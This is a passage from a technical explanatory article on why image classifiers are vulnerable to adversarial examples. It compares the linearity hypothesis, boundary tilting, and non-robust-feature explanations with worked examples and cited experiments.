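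| Data | Model | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3s against 7s | Logistic regression | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| MNIST, all digits | Softmax regression | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST, all digits | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout network of this kind misclassifies less than 1% of unaltered digits. None of these models assumes that pixels are independent given the class, so the feature-independence assumption can't be why they fail.

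A budget of 0.25 allows each pixel to change by a quarter of the range from white to black, which is easily visible. Goodfellow and colleagues justify it by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. This defence is reasonable, but the MNIST results provide little evidence about invisible changes. As an example of an invisible change, they show a picture that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, misclassified after a change of ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

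The linear account also implies that a linear model should often be confident about inputs far from any training data, because a weighted sum keeps growing as the input moves further along the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with 10,000 images of pure noise, counting an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 50%. The maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, and softmax regression, which is fully linear, made it on 59.8%. Both were badly overconfident, as the account predicts, but linearity alone doesn't explain why softmax regression did better than the network. Part of the difference probably comes from the network's output layer, because the error rate fell to 68% when the researchers changed that layer to score each digit separately.

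### Why adversarial examples transfer

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on separate halves of the MNIST training images. Perturbations made for one network caused a 5.9% error rate in a network of the same design trained on the other half, and 43% when enlarged to 0.1 per pixel. Random noise of that size caused an error rate below 3%. The pocket hypothesis does not easily explain this result, since there is no obvious reason why two extremely nonlinear functions, fitted to different images, should have pockets in the same places.

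On the linear account, a perturbation needs only a positive dot product with the second model's gradient and a large enough ε, so it doesn't have to hit a precise point. Suppose a second linear classifier has weights as large as those of the earlier 150,528-input classifier, but their signs match on only 60% of the inputs. The attack then moves 60% of the inputs the right way and 40% the wrong way, which leaves 20% of the full shift, or 2.1. This is still almost 80 times the typical effect of random noise.

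Goodfellow and colleagues varied ε along the FGSM direction for one image of a 4. The network's score for each digit changed in nearly straight stretches, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. One image isn't much evidence, but later work supports the idea that adversarial examples occupy broad regions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the decision boundary was close. In an ordinarily trained network, changes along all 50 directions were still hard to see. Between those directions, the distance to the boundary mostly varied smoothly, though they could measure it only where the altered image stayed within the valid pixel range, which for that network was at least 40% of the directions they sampled. Fifty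 dimensions is a small share of the input's 3,072, but far too many for the adversarial examples to be isolated points.

Averaging several networks does not remove the vulnerability, which also fits the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and averaged them. Perturbations made against the whole group gave it an error rate of 91.1%, and perturbations made against only one of the twelve still gave the group an error rate of 87.9%. If each network's errors came from its own isolated pockets of inputs, averaging should have cancelled them out.

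Adversarial examples occupy broad regions, which explains why a second model misclassifies them, but models often also agree on the wrong class. To explain this agreement, Goodfellow and colleagues add a stronger hypothesis that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. Because learning generalises, that classifier has roughly the same weights whichever part of the data it was trained on, so the same perturbations still cause errors.

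They tested this by making adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and giving the ones it misclassified to two shallow models. One was softmax regression, which is linear. The other was a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a stored centre and is far from linear. If the hypothesis is right, the linear model should make the same mistakes as the maxout network more often than the RBF network does.

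| | Softmax regression | RBF network |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the same wrong class as the maxout network, all examples | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| The same, counting only examples that both models got wrong | 84.6% | 54.3% |

The first row depends both on how often each model errs and on how often its errors match the deep network's. Dividing the first row by the second shows that softmax regression erred on about 65% of the examples and the RBF network on about 29%. The second row is the fairer comparison, and it also shows the linear model agreeing with the deep network much more often.

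However, two models that picked among the nine wrong digits at random would agree only 11% of the time, so 54.3% is high for a model that isn't supposed to be linear. Goodfellow and colleagues take this as a sign that the RBF network is partly linear too, noting that it matched softmax regression at about the same rate (53.6%). A simpler possibility is that some digits look alike. An altered 4 may be closer to a 9 than to a 0 for almost any classifier. The test didn't measure how often the models agree in their mistakes on unaltered digits, which would help separate the two explanations.

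Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that linear behaviour is a major cause of a significant proportion of the maxout network's mistakes and of the mistakes that carry over between models. They say that their hypothesis doesn't explain all of these mistakes.

The figures from 2013 suggest that the networks only loosely resemble a linear classifier. Perturbations made for the most accurate linear model, at 0.062 per pixel, caused error rates of only 2% and 3.9% in the two ordinary networks. Perturbations made for the most heavily penalised linear model, at 0.14, caused 48.1% and 47%. Even noise of 0.3 caused no more than 5%, so the direction of the linear models' perturbations does affect the networks, but the perturbations must be larger to cause many errors.

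The resemblance between models may also be weaker on harder data. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that different models trained on ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, don't have similar weights, and suggests that such similarity may exist only on simple datasets like MNIST and CIFAR-10. It also cites studies in which single-step attacks such as FGSM transferred better than attacks with many steps, though others dispute this. If single-step attacks do transfer better, that would fit the linear account fairly well, because a single step would mostly use the direction that models share, while many small steps would follow the details of one model.

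### Easy to train, easy to perturb

Goodfellow and colleagues conclude more broadly that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb". Researchers chose nearly linear units because gradient methods train them well, but this near-linearity also makes the models vulnerable to small perturbations.

A single sigmoid unit shows how the two could be connected. The unit computes z = w·x and passes it through an S-shaped curve. By the chain rule,

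gradient of the loss with respect to the weights = δx

gradient of the loss with respect to the input = δw

The first gradient, which training uses, and the second, which the attacker uses, both contain the factor δ, which is proportional to the slope of the curve at z. The slope is 0.25 at z = 0 but about 0.000045 at z = 10, so a unit at z = 10 blocks nearly all of both a small perturbation and the training signal. A ReLU lets both through for every positive z because its slope there is 1.

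The sketch has two gaps. The flat part of the curve protects only against small shifts in z, and an attack that moved z by 10.5, as in the worked example, would bring the unit back to the steep part. The unit could also learn on the steep part and move to the flat part afterwards, which would avoid the trade-off.

The direct evidence for a trade-off in 2014 came from networks with quadratic units. Goodfellow and colleagues tried several kinds, and every version that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack fitted its training data badly. Resistant models might be inherently hard to train, or nobody might yet have found a good way to train these ones. Goodfellow and colleagues hoped the second was true, and thought that more powerful optimisation methods might eventually remove the trade-off.

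"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also argues against the view that deep networks are especially fragile. A network with a hidden layer can be constant around each training image and still give different images different scores, which a linear classifier can't do. By the universal approximation theorem, such a network can, given enough units, approximate any reasonable function as closely as desired, including one that is flat around every training image. On this argument, the fault lies in ordinary training, which doesn't require flatness. Yet the paper ends by saying that one may also conclude that the model families themselves are "intrinsically flawed". These two explanations call for different remedies, and the 2014 experiments don't show which is right.

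### What the success of FGSM proves

Goodfellow and colleagues treat the success of an attack that takes so little computation as evidence for their explanation, and *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes it as the main support for the linearity hypothesis. It is evidence because, if networks were as erratic as the pocket hypothesis implies, an attacker could learn little from the gradient at an image about the network's behavior a distance ε away, and one step along the gradient's signs should usually fail.

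But FGSM can succeed even when the linear approximation is inaccurate, as long as the loss has risen far enough by the end of the step. This could also happen if the loss curved sharply upwards, or if the decision boundary were very close for some other reason. The 89.4% error rate therefore shows that the gradient points in a useful direction, but it doesn't show that the network is nearly linear, still less that linearity is why the network can be fooled.

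A better test of the linear explanation is whether an attack improves with more steps. Against an exactly linear two-class model, an attack with many steps ends at the same point as FGSM, x + ε sign(∇J), but against neural networks it works better than FGSM. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call the linear theory "foundational" but say that it does not easily explain why attacks with many steps, such as PGD, have this advantage. They take this as a sign that local nonlinearity matters a great deal. Their objection is sound for the improvement from additional steps, but it doesn't account for the large amount of damage that one step already does.

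Zhang and colleagues note that researchers still use and improve FGSM even though they question the hypothesis behind it, and say that this demonstrates its "practical validity". The attack does work in practice, but this doesn't show that the linear explanation is correct, because attackers can treat almost any smooth function as linear over a short distance. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) assumes local linearity to choose which wrong class to target, but also notes research in which forcing networks to be more linear made them more robust.

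Surveys have gradually come to treat the linear explanation as one of several candidates rather than the accepted answer. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) still called it one of the most widely accepted reasons, but noted that some linear classifiers don't suffer from adversarial examples. Machado and colleagues list it as one of six hypotheses and cite as evidence against it a finding that shallow classifiers are easier to fool than deep ones. That finding could just as well support it, since shallow models tend to be more linear. *Feature Averaging* (2024) describes approximate linearity as an "earlier" hypothesis, alongside the idea that networks rely on fragile but predictive patterns in the data. Salvatore and colleagues say there is still no consensus on the cause.

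Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, find too little evidence to reject the linear explanation completely, but accept that Tanay and Griffin have shown that linear behaviour can't be the only cause. They suggest that the two accounts may be compatible, because many small changes could add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues say, and push the image towards a boundary that already leans close to it.

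## Boundary tilting as a rival explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016) agree that some linear classifiers are easy to fool, but deny that linearity is the reason. They attribute the vulnerability to a decision boundary that lies close to the data. A flat boundary can be far from every image or very near to all of them, and you can't tell which from the classifier's accuracy.

### A linear classifier that is hard to fool

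Tanay and Griffin's counterexample has two classes of 100 × 100 images. In both classes, the pixels in the left half take random values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine on 5,000 images of each class, and it classified both the training images and new ones without error. Its weights were near zero on the left half and near 1 on the right.

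An attacker who takes the shortest route to this boundary has to turn the right half of the image grey, and by then a person can't tell which class the image belongs to either. Continuing the same distance again produces a member of the other class. The classifier changes its answer only when the correct answer changes too, so it has no adversarial examples.

Suppose each of the 5,000 pixels on the right has a weight of 1 and the constant is −2,500, so that a white image scores +2,500 and a black one −2,500. Changing every pixel by 0.007, the budget that fooled GoogLeNet, moves the score by 35, which is 1.4% of the way to the boundary. The small changes add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues said, but the original score is also a sum over the same 5,000 pixels, so the attacker needs a budget of 0.5 to reach the boundary.

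Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is "sufficient to cause adversarial examples". The half-image problem refutes that as a general claim, but linearity could still be part of the cause when adversarial examples do exist. Tanay and Griffin concede that the problem is very artificial, but they argue that the linear explanation does not predict which classes of images will have adversarial examples.

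### The same images with a tilted boundary

A different linear classifier for the same images would be very easy to fool. Its weights on the right half alternate from pixel to pixel like the squares of a chessboard, with 101 on white squares and −99 on black squares, instead of all being 1. The right half of every image is a single shade, so the differences from the original weights cancel and every image keeps its original score. But the absolute weights sum to 500,000 instead of 5,000, so the L-infinity budget needed to reach the boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.005, little more than one brightness step in an 8-bit image. The attack adds a faint chessboard pattern that occurs in neither class.

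The two classifiers agree on every image in the problem, so no test set drawn from it could tell them apart.

Tanay and Griffin call this mechanism boundary tilting. They picture the data as a thin sheet inside the much larger space of possible images. A boundary can cut the sheet at a right angle, or it can cut along the same line at a shallow angle and stay close to the sheet on both sides. Both boundaries divide the data identically, but with the tilted boundary, a small step off the sheet is enough to change the classifier's answer. A random step of the same size would rarely change it.

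The deviation angle δ measures how far a classifier's boundary tilts from that of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. The nearest-centroid classifier's weight vector b points from one average to the other, and its boundary lies halfway between them. The angle δ is the angle between b and the weight vector of the classifier being measured.

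They chose this reference because of a strict definition. A classifier has no adversarial examples if reflecting every image of one class in the boundary produces exactly the other class. The reflection must then also map one average image, i, onto the other, j, and only the nearest-centroid boundary does that. Writing m(i) for the reflection of i, they define the strength of the adversarial examples as

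s = arctan( ‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖ )

If the boundary passes through the midpoint between the two averages, which are a distance D apart, the two lengths are D sin δ and D cos δ, so the strength equals δ. Each average image then lies (D/2) cos δ from the boundary. In the half-image problem, D is about 70.7, so the distance is 35.4 for the original classifier. The chessboard classifier has a deviation angle of 89.4°, so its distance is only 0.35.

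The nearest-centroid classifier is partly a conventional choice of reference. It may be inaccurate and can have adversarial examples of its own, and an angle based on averages gives little information about images at the edge of a class. Using it as the reference does, however, connect tilting with the independence assumption. Naive Bayes becomes the nearest-centroid classifier when the two classes are equally common and all features follow bell curves of the same width, so assuming independence produces no tilt in that case. If the widths differ, naive Bayes divides the difference between each feature's class averages by that feature's variance, so a feature that hardly varies can get a very large weight.

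### How little accuracy a tilt costs

Real images rarely have directions with no variance at all, so tilting usually changes some answers. Tanay and Griffin calculate how many for normally distributed data centred on the boundary. Let v₁ be the data's variance along the direction the classifier originally relies on, and v₂ the variance along the direction into which it tilts. If the tilt increases from θ₁ to θ₂, the share of points that change class is

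(1/π) [ arctan(r tan θ₂) − arctan(r tan θ₁) ], where r = √(v₂/v₁)

The formula comes from stretching the low-variance direction until the cloud of points is round, which replaces tan θ with r tan θ. In a round cloud, the share of points between two lines through the centre is the angle between them divided by π.

In the paper's example, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0.000001, so r = 0.001. Increasing the tilt from 10% to 90% of a right angle (9° to 81°) raises its tangent from 0.158 to 6.314. The formula then gives an increase of (0.006314 − 0.000158)/π, or about 0.2%. The increase becomes larger at steeper tilts.

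| Final tilt | Points that change class | Typical distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of a right angle (start) | 0 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.16 |
| 99% | 2.0% | 0.016 |
| 99.9% | 18% | 0.0019 |

At 90%, the boundary is about six times closer than at the start, and hardly any labels have changed. A point one unit from the centre along the original direction now crosses the boundary after a change of only 0.156. Nearly all of that change is along the low-variance direction, where the data have a standard deviation of 0.001, so the altered point ends up about 155 standard deviations from the data. A test set drawn from the same distribution would almost never include such a point.

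### Which separating boundary training picks

When a classifier has more inputs than training examples, the training data leave the tilt largely undetermined. Suppose a linear classifier has 150,528 inputs and 10,000 training images. It can fit any labels, even random ones, unless some images are exact linear combinations of others. At least 140,528 independent directions are perpendicular to every training image, and adding any combination of them to the weights leaves every training score unchanged. If the added vector is perpendicular to the original weights and ten times as long, every training image ends up about ten times closer to the boundary. The two classifiers still have the same training accuracy and training loss, and they have nearly the same test accuracy if new images also vary little in those directions.

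The training method therefore determines which classifier is learned. On separable data, gradient descent tends towards the maximum-margin classifier, which is the one most robust to L2 attacks. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) credits Soudry and colleagues with the first rigorous proof of this tendency, for the logistic loss, in 2018. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* shows that logistic regression trained against L-infinity attacks similarly approaches a robust version of the maximum-margin direction.

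Maximizing the margin does not prevent tilting, because the margin is the distance to the closest example, and a few unusual examples can force the boundary close to all the others. Tanay and Griffin showed this by replacing 5% of the half-images with pure noise, so that no classifier could get below 2.5% error on new images. A support vector machine that tolerated some training errors misclassified 2.2% of the training images and tilted by only 3% of a right angle. When they required it to fit every training image, it tilted by 97% of a right angle. By the formula for distance, this brought the average image about 21 times closer to the boundary. The adversarial perturbations became barely visible, fine-grained noise like the kind that fooled GoogLeNet, even though the classifier was linear.

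*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) gives a reason for tilting that doesn't involve noisy examples. Wing length varies a lot and separates most birds from most insects, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird. To classify these cases correctly, a classifier must also use a feature that varies much less, such as the presence of a beak. The paper also argues that gradient descent converges slowly when the data varies much more in some directions than in others, so in practice it often stops before reaching the maximum-margin classifier, which adds to the vulnerability.

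### Regularisation and the three types

Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines on handwritten 3s and 7s with seven levels of regularisation. The deviation angle rose from 5% of a right angle with the strongest regularisation to 92% with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level. Below that level, training error approached zero while test error rose, and the weights moved into directions in which the digits vary little. They never moved into directions with no variance, because those can't help to fit the training data.

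The two researchers use these results to distinguish three types of adversarial example:

- Type 0 affects the nearest-centroid classifier itself.
- Type 1 comes with any tilt up to that of the most accurate linear classifier, and is the price of better accuracy.
- Type 2 comes with a larger tilt, which is avoidable because some other linear classifier is at least as accurate and harder to fool.

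"A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples" suggests that deep networks suffer from the avoidable kind of adversarial vulnerability, caused by overfitting and a nonlinear equivalent of tilting. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, and the evidence is mainly that the perturbations look alike.

One of their own experiments makes overfitting a less convincing explanation. They rescaled every pixel to have the same variance before training and chose the regularisation that gave the best accuracy. Test error improved slightly, to 1.2%, yet the tilt measured in the original pixels was 95% of a right angle, more than in any of the seven earlier models. They also tried giving the same variance to every principal component (principal components are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the data vary along them). The error was then 1.5%, but a change of about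 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to alter the answer. That figure is an artefact, because rounding errors had created a trace of variance in directions that should have had none, and the rescaling magnified it.

A classifier can tilt steeply without doing worse on the test set. Limiting the weights helped only when the penalty and the attacker's budget both measured changes in pixels. Distances in the inner layers of a deep network are not pixel distances, and Tanay and Griffin admit that they don't know how to regularise such networks effectively, or whether it is possible.

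### A refutation or a missing half

Tanay and Griffin also object that the linear explanation, when based on how logistic regression fails, doesn't explain why a far more sophisticated model such as GoogLeNet should fail differently. The changes that fooled logistic regression on MNIST 3s and 7s were easy to see, and in their view people can interpret them, because the pattern resembles the average 3 minus the average 7. The changes that fool GoogLeNet on ImageNet are invisible and look like random noise.

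This is a fair criticism of the 2014 evidence. But with little regularisation, their own linear classifiers on the digits and the noisy half-images also failed on barely visible, fine-grained perturbations, so the difference isn't between linear and nonlinear models as such.

A defender of the linear explanation can go further and argue that the tilting account completes it. The chessboard attack succeeds because 5,000 tiny changes, each matched to the sign of a weight, add up to a shift of 2,500 in a linear score, and FGSM finds these changes in one step. In terms of the dual-norm formula, Goodfellow and colleagues explain how a large norm lets small changes add up, while Tanay and Griffin explain how the norm can become large compared with the scores without affecting accuracy. The tilting account still refutes the claim that linearity and many inputs are enough by themselves. It also implies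 a different remedy, controlling the boundary's direction without necessarily making the model less linear.

### Attacks that leave the true label alone

The nearest-centroid classifier is only a stand-in for the correct answer. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) instead assume that a true linear classifier with weights w* determines the labels. Their "consistent" attack changes the model's prediction but leaves the true score w*·x unchanged, so the perturbation must be perpendicular to w*. The chessboard pattern qualifies because it doesn't change the total brightness of the right half.

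For an L2 budget, their condition for such an attack to exist can be written in terms of the angle φ between the model's weights and the true ones:

ε ≥ (distance from x to the model's boundary) / sin φ

If the model's weights point in the true direction w*, no consistent attack of any size exists. When the angle φ between the weights and w* is 30°, the attacker must move an input twice its distance to the boundary, and at 81° only about 1% more than that distance. When the data vary equally in all directions, as in the main data model, the true class averages differ exactly along w*, so φ equals Tanay and Griffin's deviation angle.

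The main theorem gives the error rate of a trained classifier under such attacks. It assumes normally distributed inputs with equal variance in all directions and lets the number of examples and the number of inputs grow together in a fixed ratio. Let u be the model's score, counted as positive when it agrees with the true class. For noiseless labels and L2 attacks, the share of inputs misclassified under consistent attack approaches

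P( u < ε̃ √(τ − m²) )

Here ε̃ is the budget multiplied by the square root of the number of inputs, τ is the model's mean squared weight, and m measures how far its weights agree with the true ones. For an unrestricted attacker, who may also change the true class, √τ replaces √(τ − m²). With τ = 1 and m = 0.9, the unrestricted attacker can shift the score by ε̃, but the consistent attacker can shift it by only 0.44ε̃. The rest of the apparent vulnerability comes from changes that also alter the true score.

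Vilucchio and colleagues also reproduce the effect of tilting. When the variances are unequal, two models at the same angle to the true weights can differ in vulnerability, and the one whose misplaced weight lies in low-variance directions is more vulnerable. Like Tanay and Griffin, they conclude that regularisation can help, particularly if it limits the dual norm. But they show that in their model, more data and better training reduce the tilt without eliminating it. If the true weights can take any values, even the best possible method for learning from a limited number of examples recovers them imperfectly, so consistent attacks remain possible.

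To study overparameterisation, they let hidden variables determine the label and give the classifier a varying number of noisy features derived from them. The attacker changes the hidden variables. Over the range they plot, adding features lowers the total error under consistent attack but slightly raises the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly before the attack but not after it. The extra features must therefore reduce ordinary mistakes by more than they increase successful attacks. A small neural network trained on the same kind of data showed the same pattern. With extremely many features both trends reverse, so the theory doesn't support a general rule that larger models are easier or harder to fool. The theory also leaves out how deep networks learn their own features.

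### Where the boundary is close in deep networks

Some of the best evidence on whether deep networks behave as the tilting account predicts comes from research on generalization. In the 2024 thesis *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, Mouton tested whether a network's average distance to its decision boundary predicts its test accuracy. Across eight groups of image classifiers, the ordinary distance predicted accuracy poorly, with a mean rank correlation of 0.19 (1 would be a perfect ranking). The correlation rose to 0.66 when Mouton measured the distance only along the top three to eight principal components of the data.

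The boundary's position along high-variance directions is thus usually much more informative about accuracy, as one would expect if boundaries can tilt in the other directions with little loss of accuracy. However, in three of the eight groups the ordinary distance was also a moderate or good predictor, and in one of them it did better than the restricted distance.

Mouton then examined the directions of the adversarial perturbations, using three networks from each of four groups. The top components, containing 70% of the variance in the data, accounted for about 1% or less of the perturbations. The components containing the last 1% of the variance together accounted for 40% to 80%. That share is a sum of absolute values, so thousands of tiny contributions can add up to a large total. Individually, components in the middle of the range contributed most. *Input margins can predict generalization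 too* (2023), an earlier paper on the same method, likewise found nearby boundaries along components 100 to 1,000. This resembles the digit experiment, in which the weights moved into directions with little variance but not into those with none.

These findings show that deep networks have close boundaries in the directions the tilting account predicts, but they do not show that overfitting is the cause. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, and suggests this may explain why adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks stay closer to the data.

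A low-variance direction can still be relevant to classification. Mouton describes two classes that differ only in whether one feature is centred on +1 or −1, while the other features are noise with a standard deviation of 10. The direction that separates the classes has less variance than the noise, so a boundary that followed the largest variations would be useless. Similarly, a beak can distinguish a hummingbird from an insect even if it accounts for little of the variance. Principal components are computed without class labels, so they can't show whether a network that relies on a low-variance direction is fitting noise or using real evidence.

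## Many weakly predictive features as a rival explanation

Directions in which the data vary little can still help predict the class, so the vulnerability may come from the data themselves. If the most accurate way to tell two classes apart is to combine many weakly predictive features, any accurate classifier will combine them, whatever its form, and an attacker who can reverse those features will fool it.

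### One good feature and 10,000 faint ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the simplest version of this argument. In its model, the class y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p, for instance 95%, and −y otherwise. The other d features are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

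If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of one weak feature matches the class 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, 0.03, but a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the class 99.87% of the time. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the true class, the mean of the average moves from 0.03 to −0.03, and the average's sign matches the class only 0.13% of the time.

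| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy after the shift of 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of one weak feature | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Sign of the average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Naive Bayes on all the features | 99.95% | 0.6% |
| First feature alone | 95% | 95% |

The shift is small compared with each weak feature's standard deviation of 1, and it can't change the sign of the first feature, which is always +1 or −1.

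The averaging rule is naive Bayes applied to the weak features. The log-ratio for a weak feature with value x is 2ηx, so naive Bayes adds up the weak features and multiplies the total by 0.06, which doesn't change the sign. The independence assumption is true here, because once the class is known, no feature gives any information about another. Naive Bayes computes the exact odds, so no classifier can be more accurate on ordinary data. It is still vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, so vulnerability doesn't require a false independence assumption.

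Tilting does not explain the failure either. On the weak features, the averaging rule is the nearest-centroid classifier, so its deviation angle is zero and its adversarial examples are type 0 in Tanay and Griffin's terms.

Their half-image problem also had thousands of equally weighted features, but each differed by 1.0 between the classes, whereas each weak feature here differs by 0.06 on average. The attacker has to move every feature by half that difference, which takes a budget of 0.03 here, compared with 0.5 in the half-image problem.

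Tsipras and colleagues prove that no other kind of classifier can escape. Suppose the attacker shifts every weak feature of a +1 example by 2η. Those features now have exactly the distribution they would have in a −1 example. If the first feature is +1, the altered example is indistinguishable from a genuine −1 example whose first feature happens to be wrong. A classifier can only be more than 95% accurate if it overrules the first feature in many of those genuine cases, and then it will also overrule it in the altered ones. The resulting bound is

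accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

where δ is the error rate without an attack. For p = 0.95 the multiplier is 19, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% under attack. The argument never mentions how the classifier works, and more training data wouldn't change it.

A linear classifier can still be robust on these data if it is trained to be. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a linear support vector machine trained in the ordinary way has more than 99% accuracy without an attack and less than 1% with one (for slightly larger η than in the example). If training minimises the loss under attack instead, the classifier relies on the first feature, and its accuracy is p with or without an attack, for any perturbation budget below 1. In the example, this lowers accuracy without an attack from 99% to 95%. They found a similar pattern on MNIST, where an ordinary linear classifier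 gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the digit. Leaving those pixels out of ordinary training made the classifier more robust but less accurate.

Photographs may not resemble this model. People seem to recognise objects in photographs accurately and robustly, which would be impossible if the bound applied to them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle clues that people don't respond to. They add that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, ordinary training may still produce one that relies on brittle clues.

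### When a robust classifier needs more data

In a second model, a robust and accurate classifier exists, but the learner may not have enough examples to find it. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) considers two classes with means θ and −θ and normally distributed noise of equal variance in every feature.

Suppose each of 10,000 features averages +1 in the positive class and −1 in the negative class, with noise that has a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier can use a single labelled example as its weight vector, with the signs reversed if the example comes from the negative class. It gets only about 1 new example in 20,000 wrong, because the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in a new input, so their products mostly cancel when summed.

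An attacker can match the sign of every weight, so the noise in the weights adds up rather than cancelling. The absolute weights sum to about 40,700, most of it noise, so a change of ε = 0.5 per feature shifts the score by about 20,300. The typical score is 10,000, so nearly every input ends up in the wrong class. If the learner averages 25 examples instead, the typical score stays the same but the absolute weights sum to about 11,700. The same attack then shifts the score by about 5,800, and almost no inputs change class.

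Schmidt and colleagues prove the general result for noise that grows as the fourth root of d. One example is enough to learn a classifier with an ordinary error rate of at most 1%, but a robust classifier needs on the order of ε²√d examples. No learning method can do much better, whatever kind of classifier it produces. For a fixed ε, robustness therefore requires about √d times as much data, up to a logarithmic factor.

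They found signs of such a shortage in practice. Under attack, an adversarially trained network classified almost all CIFAR-10 training images correctly, but only 47% of test images. On MNIST, its accuracy under attack was nearly the same on training and test images.

Linearity does matter in a further model, which may explain why MNIST is easier. Each feature is exactly +1 or −1, and matches the usual value for its class slightly more than half the time. Any method that learns a linear classifier again needs far more data to be robust, and the amount grows nearly in proportion to d. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 can again learn from one example, because a small perturbation can't change a feature's sign and rounding therefore removes the perturbation. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and Schmidt and colleagues report that adding such a rounding step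 to a network gave nearly the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1. Rounding would destroy much of the evidence in photographs, which have many shades.

### Learning from mislabelled images

These models show what could happen. To test whether real images contain such clues, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, 2019) trained networks on images whose only correct clues came from adversarial perturbations.

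They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, f is useful if it correlates with the class, so that the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive when an attacker makes y·f as small as the budget allows. A useful feature that fails this second test is a non-robust feature. For a linear feature with weights a, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, gives the usefulness under attack as

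usefulness without attack − ε × (dual norm of a) / (standard deviation of a·x)

For the average in Tsipras's model, this is 0.95 − 1.90 = −0.95, so the attack makes the feature as misleading as it was informative before.

The main experiment has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on labelled images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class and add a small perturbation that makes the network choose it.
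3. Relabel the altered image with the target class. To a person, a slightly altered dog now has the label "cat".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

In one version the researchers picked the target at random. In the other they used a fixed rule, such as giving every dog the target "cat".

| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
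|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, targets by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. If the new network had learned only what people can see, it would have learned that things shaped like dogs are cats and misclassified nearly every real dog. But it got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps to classify unaltered images. The perturbation that turned a dog into a "cat" must contain patterns that real cats have.

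This result is hard to explain if adversarial examples exploit only a network's accidental errors, since errors peculiar to the first network wouldn't help the second recognise real cats. It also suggests why adversarial examples transfer, because networks trained on the same kind of images tend to learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the relabelled images, and the kinds that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

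Another experiment aimed to remove the non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, an unrelated image was adjusted until the two produced matching internal features in an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the adjusted images, with the labels of the original training images, produced a network with some robustness. When the images were instead adjusted using an ordinary network's features, the newly trained network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The training method was the same both times, so the difference came from the data.

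Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reports a similar effect in a toy network that compresses and reconstructs 100 features. Of these, 30 were strong and 70 were 30 times weaker. With adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 weak features, whereas with ordinary training it kept all 100 in two of the four settings. Because Elimadi made the weak features small enough for an attacker to swamp, the experiment illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

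Ilyas and colleagues also connect their account to the geometry of the data, using the example of two classes that have normal distributions with the same covariance. The most accurate classifier gives extra weight to directions with little variance, because a small difference between the classes is easier to detect there. An attacker with an L2 budget can move the input equally far in any direction, so the classifier is most vulnerable along those directions. Robust training acts as if the data varied more in every direction, which reduces the extra weight. The extra weight is an example of what Tanay and Griffin call type 1 boundary tilting, which improves accuracy.

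### Bugs as well as features

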